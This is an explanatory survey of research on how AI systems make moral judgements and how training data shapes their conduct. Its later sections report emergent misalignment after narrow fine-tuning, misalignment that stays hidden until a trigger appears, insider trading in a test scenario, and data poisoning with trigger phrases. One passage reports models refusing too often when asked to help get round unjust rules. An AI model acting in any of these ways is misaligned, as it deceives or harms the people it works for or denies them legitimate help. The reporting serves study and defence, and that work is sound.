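Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). Guarini trained small networks on brief descriptions of one person killing another or letting them die, with a motive or a consequence attached, such as self-defence or making money. Each example came with a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable, but no principle. The networks could classify some new cases sensibly, so a learner doesn't need to consult explicit principles to do that. Guarini was more doubtful that a learner could revise its judgements without principles. Someone who notices that they have judged two similar cases differently asks which difference between the cases matters, and Guarini argued that principles best explain this kind of revision.

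By 2020, researchers could start with language models already trained on large amounts of text. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. In the everyday part, a model has to classify whether the narrator of a scenario does something clearly wrong. After training on the dataset, RoBERTa-large, a leading model of the time, classified about 90% of the ordinary test cases correctly, but only about 63% of a harder set from which the researchers had removed cases that could be answered from superficial cues. Since guessing would score around 50%, much of the model's apparent judgement probably came from such cues.

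Later models scored better but had the same weakness. In 2022, Joshua Albrecht and colleagues reported that a new way of prompting a language model made it more accurate than people on part of ETHICS. However, its mistakes differed systematically from human mistakes, and the researchers could easily alter an example to flip the model's answer.

Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021, learned from about 1.7 million of people's moral judgements about everyday situations. Human raters accepted up to 92% of its answers. It could draw some distinctions that a simple rule would miss. For example, it judged that killing a bear was wrong, that killing one to save your child was acceptable, and that killing one to please your child was wrong. But people who tried the public version soon found that it would approve of genocide "if it makes everybody happy". That phrase probably accompanied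 harmless acts in most of Delphi's training examples. A high average score had again hidden a failure on a serious case that no human judge would have found difficult.

### Rewording a dilemma

Today's language models learn about morality from far more text, and from later training in how to respond to users. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how stable their verdicts are. It uses 2,939 personal dilemmas posted from January to March 2025 on "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was at fault. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judged each dilemma. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

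Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then wrote eleven new versions of each dilemma. Three made surface edits, such as removing one sentence or mentioning the weather, two changed the point of view, and six added a persuasive cue, such as saying that everyone the narrator had talked to agreed with them. Two people checked 100 of the new versions and judged that all kept the central conflict. A model's verdict on a new version counts as a flip if it differs from the model's most common verdict in three runs on the original.

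Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, persuasive cues 10.8% and changes in point of view 24.3%. The table gives the percentages for each model. The first column is the share of dilemmas on which a model contradicted itself across three runs on the same text. The last two columns come from a smaller test on 100 unaltered posts, in which only the format of the question changed.

| Model | Same text, three runs | Surface edit | Persuasive cue | Point of view | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved |
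|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 12.1 | 17.2 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2 | 7.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 13 | 11 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4 | 8.2 | 10.6 | 27.0 | 27 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8 | 7.6 | 10.0 | 30.2 | 30 | 21 |

Surface edits probably have a small effect of their own, which is clearest in GPT-4.1, the steadiest model. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the surface flips as mostly noise because the models disagreed with themselves on 4–13% of dilemmas anyway, but this comparison slightly overstates the noise. The self-disagreement rate counts a dilemma if any of three runs differs, whereas a flip compares one new answer with the usual one. If there are two plausible verdicts, a fourth run on the same text would differ from the usual verdict at only about one to two thirds of the self-disagreement rate in the first column.

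The effect of point of view is much too large to be noise. In the third-person versions, which called the narrator "the main person", 27.3% of verdicts flipped. More surprisingly, 21.3% flipped in the first-person versions, where the narrator still told the story but the forum's usual abbreviation was replaced with "Am I at fault?" and its other jargon was removed. The models seem to have partly learned how people on that forum assign blame, and a few words were enough to change whether they applied it.

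Most flips (58%) changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, and those that blamed everyone or no one were the least stable. In one post, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink a caffeinated tea, and three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with the sentence "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the models blamed him. A human reader might also think less of him for that sentence, so persuasive cues like this one are a weaker test of stability than the other changes.

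The format of the question mattered as much as the point of view. The researchers took 1,200 of the texts, some original and some altered, and varied only how they asked for a judgement. One format asked for the explanation before the verdict, and another moved the instructions into the system message, a separate block of standing instructions. Across these structured formats, verdicts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Some agreement would occur by chance, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for:

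$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers reported a kappa of 0.55, which implies a *p*ₑ of about 28%. Agreement between the formats was therefore a little over halfway from the chance level to perfect agreement.

When the models received the story without a request for a verdict, they often gave sympathetic advice, and the share of answers blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Another model sorted this free advice into verdicts. Two people who tried the same task agreed only 66.1% of the time, so some of the drop comes from the sorting, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it. A company could change how often its assistant blames people just by redesigning the form people use to ask for advice.

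Four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in the 1,200-text sample. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, had already found that question format matters, since relabelling the options could change which moral preferences a model seemed to have.

### Whether newer models are steadier

The four main models came out between September 2024 and April 2025, so they are far behind current ones. Tests on newer models suggest that rewording now matters less. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five frontier models gave the same judgement on 90–100% of paraphrased cases, with or without extended reasoning. But without reasoning, three of the five gave inconsistent judgements in 20–30% of comparisons that changed a person's demographic details. Reasoning reduced this inconsistency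 substantially.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) used a more demanding test, rewording the morally important phrases in medical dilemmas, such as a patient's stated preference. Each phrase had ten paraphrases, which changed between a fifth and all of its words. On average, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed fewer than 9% of their decisions at any level of rewording, which was not statistically different from the 3% they changed when asked the same question again. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found no reliable change in four models across 262 paraphrased prompts, some of which asked whether to bring a dog or a watercolour painting in from the rain first.

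These results are encouraging, but paraphrases are most like the surface edits, which the older models also handled fairly well. The results provide little evidence about how models handle changes in point of view or question format, where the older models did worst. A model's verdict can also differ from its conduct, as the example of the toddler and the knife showed.

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports a much less reassuring result from a study of conduct. The study used a well-known scenario in which a model trades shares for a company and has a chance to use inside information. It varied details that should make no difference and measured their effect on the model's conduct with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. In four models, changing the manager's name or the share's ticker symbol had a weak to moderate effect, between 0.11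 and 0.16. Changing the wording and sentence structure had an effect above 0.53, which is strong by the usual standards.

Three other models, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, never broke the rule in 27,000 altered trials. They may have a robust disposition not to trade on inside information. But the scenario had been public for years, so they may instead have learned to recognise it. If so, their good behaviour might not carry over to an unfamiliar kind of fraud. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to test the models with a different temptation they had never encountered, rather than with more paraphrases of the same scenario.

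### Changes that ought to matter

A model that always gave the same answer would be perfectly stable, and useless. Judging well also means changing the verdict when something morally relevant changes, which is what particularists emphasise. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied this with 302 dilemmas in which an action breaks a common moral rule for the sake of some benefit. For example, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. Some variations spelled out the benefit, others described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third kind turned strangers into relatives. For each variation, the researchers measured the shift

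$$\text{shift} = P(\text{breaks the rule} \mid \text{variation}) - P(\text{breaks the rule} \mid \text{original})$$

The researchers asked the models about each scenario 60 times, using three question formats and both orders of the options, so that the effects of format would largely average out. Of the 22 models, 19 usually followed the rule in the original dilemmas. Nearly all became more willing to break it in the variations, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules strictly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as the others, so how strictly a model followed the rules didn't predict how much context would affect it.

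Whether a given shift is an improvement depends on one's moral views. Many people think you may do more for your own child than for a stranger, but few would want an ambulance dispatcher to think that way on duty. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they had no variations that added morally irrelevant details. Some of the shift might therefore come from the added text itself.

The researchers also put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. People's answers shifted most when the victim was a relative (by 12.2 points), then for vivid suffering (10.5) and least for an explicit benefit (8.3), but most of the models responded most strongly to the explicit benefit. GPT-4o-mini agreed best with people on the original dilemmas, in 65% of cases. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed in only 35%, yet for two of the three kinds of variation its shifts resembled people's more closely than did those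 of models with higher agreement. This is thin evidence that agreement on familiar cases can fail to carry over to new ones. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and 15 of the 18 correlations that the researchers list for six models fall short of that.

### Training for steadier verdicts

One response to unstable verdicts is to train a model to be more consistent. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports an attempt to improve moral judgement by rewarding good arguments. The training increased consistency but did not improve moral judgement.

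Researchers took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared all 28 pairs of answers in both orders and picked the better argument each time. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to produce answers like the winning ones. There was some support for using the model's choices as a reward, because on arguments written by people, its clear preferences matched those of human raters 78.5% of the time.

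After training, the model was more decisive. Reversing the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas from another source flipped 6.6% of its verdicts, down from 14.3% before training. Its advice to people with everyday problems contained much less hedging. It also used "must" and "should", the words the reward had favoured most, far more often.

The model's judgement didn't improve after training. When it was given personal conflicts told from each side in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of them, compared with 45.3% before. It accepted a questionable assumption in the user's account more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at choosing the correct moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. It became more consistent only in the role that the training had rewarded. When it compared pairs of human arguments, reversing their order changed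 its preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9%.

Two other versions of the training gave similar results. The study used one small model and trained each version only once, so a larger model might behave differently. But it shows how a developer could train a model to pass a consistency test without making it wiser. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest a plausible reason: a model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs premises, and the easiest ones to use are those the user has just supplied. If someone describes a quarrel but leaves out their own part in it, a confident adviser of this kind would be worse for them than a hesitant one.

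### Moral performance and moral competence

A distinction proposed by Julia Haas and colleagues in *Nature* in February 2026 helps explain these results. Moral performance is giving morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. UAB Reporter (2026), the staff magazine of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, quotes a co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, as saying, "You can perform well but not understand." Competence in this sense does not require motivation, responsibility or concern for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that one could reserve the term for agents that have all three, and that current models would then clearly lack competence.

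The weaker sense is the useful one for deciding what to trust, because it concerns how behaviour carries over to new cases. If a model condemns a lie because of words that usually accompany condemnation, rather than because the lie betrays someone, it has learned a shortcut. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at large scale.

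The facsimile problem is the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from an imitation of it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that it reaches a moral answer by anything like the reasoning the answer seems to express. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle the matter, since the stated reasons may not be the real ones. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models used the language of mature moral reasoning almost regardless of the dilemma, and that some chose actions that didn't fit their justifications.

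Haas and colleagues therefore want tests that try to prove a model incompetent. These should use cases that are unlikely to be in the training data, such as unusual family relationships created by artificial insemination. Testers should vary the wording and format of each question. They should also change both morally relevant and irrelevant details, and check that only the relevant ones affect the answer. For example, deceiving your spouse is usually wrong but fine for a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva mainly tested changes to irrelevant details, and Sauter and Schirmer changes to relevant ones, but a competent model has to pass both tests on the same cases. Cultures also differ about which details are relevant, and no test will remove that difficulty.

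Earlier evaluations seldom tested for competence in this way. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 evaluations published between 2020 and 2025. All but one scored models on their verdicts, and 52 compared answers with a reference such as a majority vote or an expert's opinion. Only three tested whether a model could recognise that it needed more information. The survey found only one that gave the model raw information and required it to extract the morally relevant details. In the others, whoever wrote the scenario had already selected those details. That omission is serious for a controller, which receives camera images rather than a written statement that a child is frightened.

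In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps models when irrelevant details are left out of a scenario. They compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. Without irrelevant details, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. When the researchers added such details, several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant facts.

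Newer work from the same group has reversed part of that finding. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar concedes that the first study, with only twelve cases, was too small. The group has since built 1,000 cases and added distractions such as irrelevant details and chat transcripts. Capable models identified largely the same relevant features with or without the distractions, while a very small model failed badly. Lazar accepts that the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

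*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), also from Lazar's group, argues that other researchers have overstated the models' weakness. On MoReBench, a set of dilemmas with marking criteria written by philosophers, the best models had met only 60–70% of the criteria. But the models had been analysing cases, while the philosophers had been writing criteria. When the models were given the philosophers' task, they scored up to 89%. Their low marks were partly due to how the benchmark asked for an answer, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found the same effect of format in moral verdicts.

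Lazar is less satisfied with how coherent the judgements are. The group made "ladders" of seven statements that should become steadily more attractive, for instance because more people benefit, and had models choose between each statement and the same alternative. A model with coherent values should choose a higher statement at least as often as a lower one. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this test, compared with 10% for a model without the later stages of training. They seemed less coherent on topics further from that training, but the group hasn't yet properly tested whether this distance is the cause.

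Models also struggle to recognise when a rule doesn't deserve obedience, a skill particularists would consider essential. Lazar's group asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and included control cases in which a refusal would be right. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both sets of cases. xAI's Grok instead helped with many of the plainly harmful requests. Claude and Gemini did better, but they also refused too often when the rule was bad. A GPT model would look very stable in a paraphrase test on these bad-rule cases, because it would give the same wrong answer each time.

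All of this concerns text. Only five of the 69 evaluations in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues used anything other than text. Lazar's group has labelled 190 first-person video clips for their moral significance, but Lazar makes no firm claims about how well models make moral judgements from visual input.

### Whether people do any better

One reply to the evidence on instability is that wording sways people too. The survey by Sauter and Schirmer found significant shifts for all three kinds of variation. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas influenced their judgements about as much as it influenced other people's. If we let people make ethical decisions despite this, it seems unfair to demand perfect stability from a machine.

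The reply is right that perfection is the wrong standard, but that doesn't show that models are as stable as people, and hardly any of this research can settle the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested no human readers, so nobody knows how many people would change their verdict when "I" becomes "the main person". Sauter and Schirmer showed each participant only one version of each dilemma and pooled the answers, so their results show how a group shifts but not how often individuals reverse their verdicts. A fair comparison would give the same people both versions, far enough apart that they had forgotten the first, and would repeat some questions unchanged to measure how often people contradict themselves anyway. It would also have to separate changes that should affect the verdict from those that shouldn't, since the same influence may be a bias in one case and good judgement in another.

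In the closest study to such a comparison, the models did worse than people. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder put the same moral dilemmas to people and several language models in 2025. The models preferred doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not, so their advice could reverse when the question asked about refraining instead of acting. These were older models, so the comparison is worth repeating with current ones.

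A machine should be compared with the people it would replace, in the conditions in which they work. A robotaxi should be compared with drivers who have a second or two to react, and a system that allocates donated organs with a committee that has time to discuss each case. Lazar adds that institutions limit human inconsistency. A nurse can question a doctor's decision and a court can overturn an official's, so a fair test would compare whole arrangements of this kind rather than one person with one model.

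A network that makes mistakes as often as doctors do could still do more harm. Suppose one doctor in ten misjudges how urgent a case is because the patient describes it in an unusual way. The patient can see another doctor, who will probably get it right. If every hospital uses the same network and it misjudges her case because of how she describes it, she will get the same wrong answer wherever she goes. A shared network also makes cheating easier, because people can try hundreds of descriptions on a copy until one works, then use it at every hospital.

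## How training data shape conduct, and how small changes alter it

Hospitals that use the same neural network also rely on the same training data and on the choices of whoever assembled it. Choices that look minor can have wide effects. In recent experiments, training a language model on a few hundred examples about one subject changed how it behaved on many others.

### The habits of the people imitated

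A network that imitates people by minimising squared error learns an average. With enough recordings and a flexible enough network, the policy with the lowest expected error is

$$\pi^*(o) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid o]$$

which is the average of the actions people took in situation *o*. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the recordings come from drivers who leave cyclists 0.9 metres and the rest from drivers who leave 1.5 metres. If nothing in the camera image shows which kind of driver is at the wheel, the best imitator leaves 1.02 metres. None of the drivers chose that gap, and neither did the engineers, who may simply have hired whoever was available.

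The average can also depend on who is in front of the car. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white pedestrians for drivers to stop. A network that imitated those drivers would reduce its error by copying the difference, as long as the images contained some sign of skin colour. Leaving race out of the labels wouldn't help, because the network learns from the pixels.

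Yoldas and colleagues looked for such biases in general-purpose models, which some researchers now use to guide driving decisions. They took 3,157 written street scenes in which a pedestrian wanted to cross, added a description of the pedestrian, and asked each model whether the car should stop. GPT-4o nearly always stopped. Few of the differences in its results were statistically significant, and some of those were as small as half a percentage point. Qwen-3, a small open model, stopped 92% of the time when the text gave no gender but only 61% for women. It stopped for just 10% of people described as paralysed, though this may partly reflect confusion, since the scenes described someone about to walk across a road.

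The models' biases differed. Mistral, another small model, stopped slightly more often for women than for men. The experiment didn't trace any of the differences to training data, so inherited driving habits are only a plausible explanation. In a second test, models that read images judged whether a pedestrian meant to cross and whether the pedestrian needed the car to stop. Even after answering yes to both questions, they typically told the car to stop only 1–30% of the time, depending on the model. A car that followed this advice would endanger everyone, though none of these models was driving a real car.

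### Asking the public instead

A developer who doesn't want to copy what drivers do could ask people what a car ought to do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) did this with a website that showed a driverless car whose brakes had failed and two possible outcomes, each of which killed a different group. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

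The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed a group's chance of survival, averaging over the other factors. For age, this was

$$\Delta = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{old}) = 0.49$$

so when the choice was between young and old, people spared the young roughly three times out of four. Preferences for sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer were also strong.

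These preferences varied by region. The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern one, which includes most of Latin America. People in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. A car's choices would therefore depend on which region's answers it learned from. The participants were volunteers who had found a website, so even 40 million answers may not represent any country well.

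Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues turned the survey into a decision procedure. They estimated how heavily each participant weighed each feature of an outcome, then averaged these weights over all participants. A car would add up the average weights of the features in each outcome and choose the outcome with the higher total. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) shows that averaging treats minorities badly. Picture each group's weights as an arrow, with an angle θ between the arrows of the majority and the minority, and an angle φ between the majority's arrow and the average. If the arrows are equally long and disputed cases point in all directions equally, the minority wins a share φ/θ of the disputes, where

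$$\tan\varphi = \frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\theta}$$

and α is the minority's share of the population. A minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes when the arrows are at right angles, but only about 13% when they are 150 degrees apart. The more a minority disagrees with everyone else, the less its votes count.

Counting preferences more fairly wouldn't answer the more basic objection that a popular preference may be wrong. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts about people, and that adding up such facts doesn't establish what anyone ought to do. People may also answer out of prejudice. The survey supports this worry, because respondents somewhat preferred to spare executives over homeless people.

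*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using the answers to test whether a machine acts morally. A model would lose marks on such a test for treating the executive and the homeless person equally. The same problem affects bin Ahmad and Takemoto's 2025 study of 52 language models. The study found that larger models were closer to the public's overall preferences, according to *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), but this doesn't show that larger models are more ethical.

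Awad and colleagues accept that public preferences shouldn't necessarily decide the rules, but they argue for collecting them because people may refuse to buy, or share the road with, cars whose rules they find repugnant. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled out distinctions by age, which conflicts with the strong preference for sparing children. A government that adopts the German rule now knows it will have to defend the rule after a car kills a child. Giving governments this warning is a good use of the survey, and it doesn't require training a car on the answers.

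### People whom the data leave out

Training usually minimises an average error, so it puts little pressure on a network to do well on rare cases. Consider a pedestrian detector, a network that marks people in camera images. If a fraction *q* of the pedestrians in its data are children, its overall miss rate is

$$m = (1-q)\,m_{\text{adult}} + q\,m_{\text{child}}$$

Suppose that one pedestrian in 50 is a child, and that a pedestrian detector misses 40% of children and 20% of adults. Halving its misses of children would lower the overall miss rate by 0.4 percentage points. Cutting its misses of adults from 20% to 19.6% would lower it by about as much, so nothing in training favors the first improvement unless engineers give children extra weight or collect more images of them.

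Real pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults, as *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* reported in 2019. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets and found that the miss rate was on average 20.14 percentage points higher for children. The overall gaps were only 1.19 points by gender and 0.44 points by skin tone, although the detectors missed women more often than men at night.

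The gap by skin tone may be larger than Li and colleagues found. Earlier research, cited in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), found higher miss rates for people with darker skin. Li and colleagues counted only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed, so their results may not hold for people who are far away or half hidden. They could study skin tone in only one dataset, from the United States, because the European ones contained too few dark-skinned people. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring a group's miss rate to within five percentage points takes about 740 people from that group. If the group makes up 1% of pedestrians, that requires images of about 74,000 pedestrians.

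Scarce training data may not fully explain the gap for children, who are also smaller and take up fewer pixels. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* therefore separates a pedestrian's height in the image from the pedestrian's group. Robotaxis often carry laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, so we can't infer how often a robotaxi fails to detect a child from a research detector's miss rate.

### Insecure code and unrelated bad advice

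Biased recordings and a lack of children in the training data affect conduct in ways an engineer could anticipate. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a much less obvious effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful and harmless, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with computer code, and the assistant's reply contained a security flaw that neither of them mentioned, such as letting anyone on the computer alter a file.

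The researchers then asked both models eight open questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original almost never did. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although no training example had done either. Broad bad conduct that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

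Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, so fine-tuning alone wasn't responsible. In the educational control, the replies contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers, although *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that it wrote insecure code about as often as the first model. Changing a few words in the users' requests had therefore largely prevented the broader misalignment without changing the coding habit the model learned.

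One explanation is that examples of unrequested insecure code fit both a narrow policy of writing insecure code and a broad policy of harming the user. When a teacher asks for the code, the examples no longer fit the broad policy. A language model may already have something like the broad policy because its training text contains so much about villains. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origins of internal features that control the effect, and repeatedly found stories of villainous characters and domination.

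Broad misalignment can arise without training on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, without any examples of bad conduct to copy.

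### Which examples do the damage

Bad examples don't all contribute equally. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned an open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and then asked it 44 questions ten times each. About 45% of the answers were misaligned. To find out which examples were responsible, they used training-data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour would change if a given example counted for slightly more in training. In the standard theory, the influence of example *m* is

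$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m} = -\nabla_\theta \phi^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell_m$$

where φ measures the behaviour, *w* is the example's importance in training and ℓ is the model's error on it. Each ∇ is a list of slopes, one for every weight in the network, and *H* describes how the total error curves as the weights change. An example has a high influence if reducing the error on it would move the weights in a direction that also increases the bad behaviour. Since *H* is far too large to calculate for a language model, the researchers used approximations.

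They checked the estimates by removing examples and retraining, with twelve runs for each test. Removing a random 20% made almost no difference. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The difference was larger with small sets. Training on one 5% subset, about 295 examples, produced up to 60% misaligned answers, more than training on the whole set, while another 5% subset produced 20%.

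Some of this contrast probably reflects how well the model learned the bad advice itself, because it also gave bad career advice somewhat less reliably after training on the least influential fifth of the data. Still, someone reading the examples would have missed much of the difference. WildGuard, a program that detects harmful text, classified every example as unsafe, and its confidence was usually a poorer guide than the influence estimates. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a developer can't rely on a list of dangerous examples made for another model.

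Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted which questions would go wrong before any harmful training took place. They fed the training prompts to the original model and averaged its internal activity, a long list of numbers, to get a centre *c*. For each of 822 new questions, they compared the model's activity *h* with that centre:

$$d = 1 - \cos(h, c)$$

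They then carried out the harmful training and had another model score the answers for evil. Questions closer to the training data produced worse answers, with a mean correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. This is a strong relationship, but the figure overstates how well the method works, because it comes from the best-performing layer of each network and from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, which hide much of the variation between individual questions.

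The form of the training examples matters as well as their content. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by about half on average. Similarity to the test questions can't fully explain this, because the questions were ordinary chat and rewriting code as advice also reduced misalignment.

### Examples that look harmless

Harmless training examples can have effects similar to those of harmful ones, so filtering out the harmful ones may not be enough. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% after training on slightly wrong solutions and more than 60% after training on the most absurd ones. The researchers also taught models single false claims about current events. Misalignment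 was greatest when a model asserted the new claim while measurements of its internal activity still favoured the old one.

Two content filters flagged at most 2.2% of any of these false-fact datasets, but at least 76% of openly harmful financial and medical advice. This could matter for routine updates, because new true facts also contradict what a model learned earlier. Examples that described a whole world in which the false claim was true caused less misalignment than bare assertions in 11 of 12 cases.

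Opinions can spread in the same way. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 defensible, dryly written answers about economics that leaned to the right. The model's answers on criminal justice and the environment also moved to the right, and another copy trained on left-leaning answers moved to the left. Training on 100 examples of a preference for country music raised the model's score for extreme views from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale of 0 to 1. The test questions deliberately invited extreme answers, so the score doesn't describe ordinary conversations. But all the datasets passed OpenAI's screening, and a company that fine-tuned a model on its house style could cause a similar shift by accident.

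### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Real training data usually contain a few bad examples among many good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model trained on such a mixture can look safe when it isn't. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

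Insecure code had a stronger effect. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked for them in a template that resembled code. The educational control was also less safe than it had seemed. When the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on the control data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, though GPT-4o models trained on it hardly ever did.

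Testing a model only on text can also miss misalignment that appears when it is given images. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned a small model that accepts both, using photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They then scored its responses to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for misalignment, keeping the worst of three responses to each question. After the lightest fine-tuning, the model scored about 1 on text questions, much like the original model, but 39 on questions about images.

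Gulati and Raval also report that a training set with only 10% harmful examples raised the picture score from 1.37 to 39.12. They give the same score and margin of error for the lightest fine-tuning, which used only harmful examples. One of the two figures may be a copying error, so the 10% result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Deliberate poisoning

Unlike the changes described so far, which could happen by accident, data poisoning is deliberate. An attacker inserts training examples that make a model misbehave, often only when it meets a trigger the attacker chose. Such a model behaves normally in tests without the trigger. In an early demonstration from 2017, Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained a network to read road signs but to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the stop sign had a small sticker on it.

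The success of a poisoning attack can depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data, so learning from more text does not necessarily protect a large model. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The same number worked for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, even though the larger model had learned from more than 20 times as much text.

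The experiment shows that adding clean data may not dilute an attack. But producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the experiment didn't show that 250 documents could teach something as complicated as subtly dangerous advice. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, whereas poisoning a robot's demonstrations normally requires access to the people or files that supply them, so it matters a great deal where a manufacturer gets its demonstrations.

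### The same data, different results

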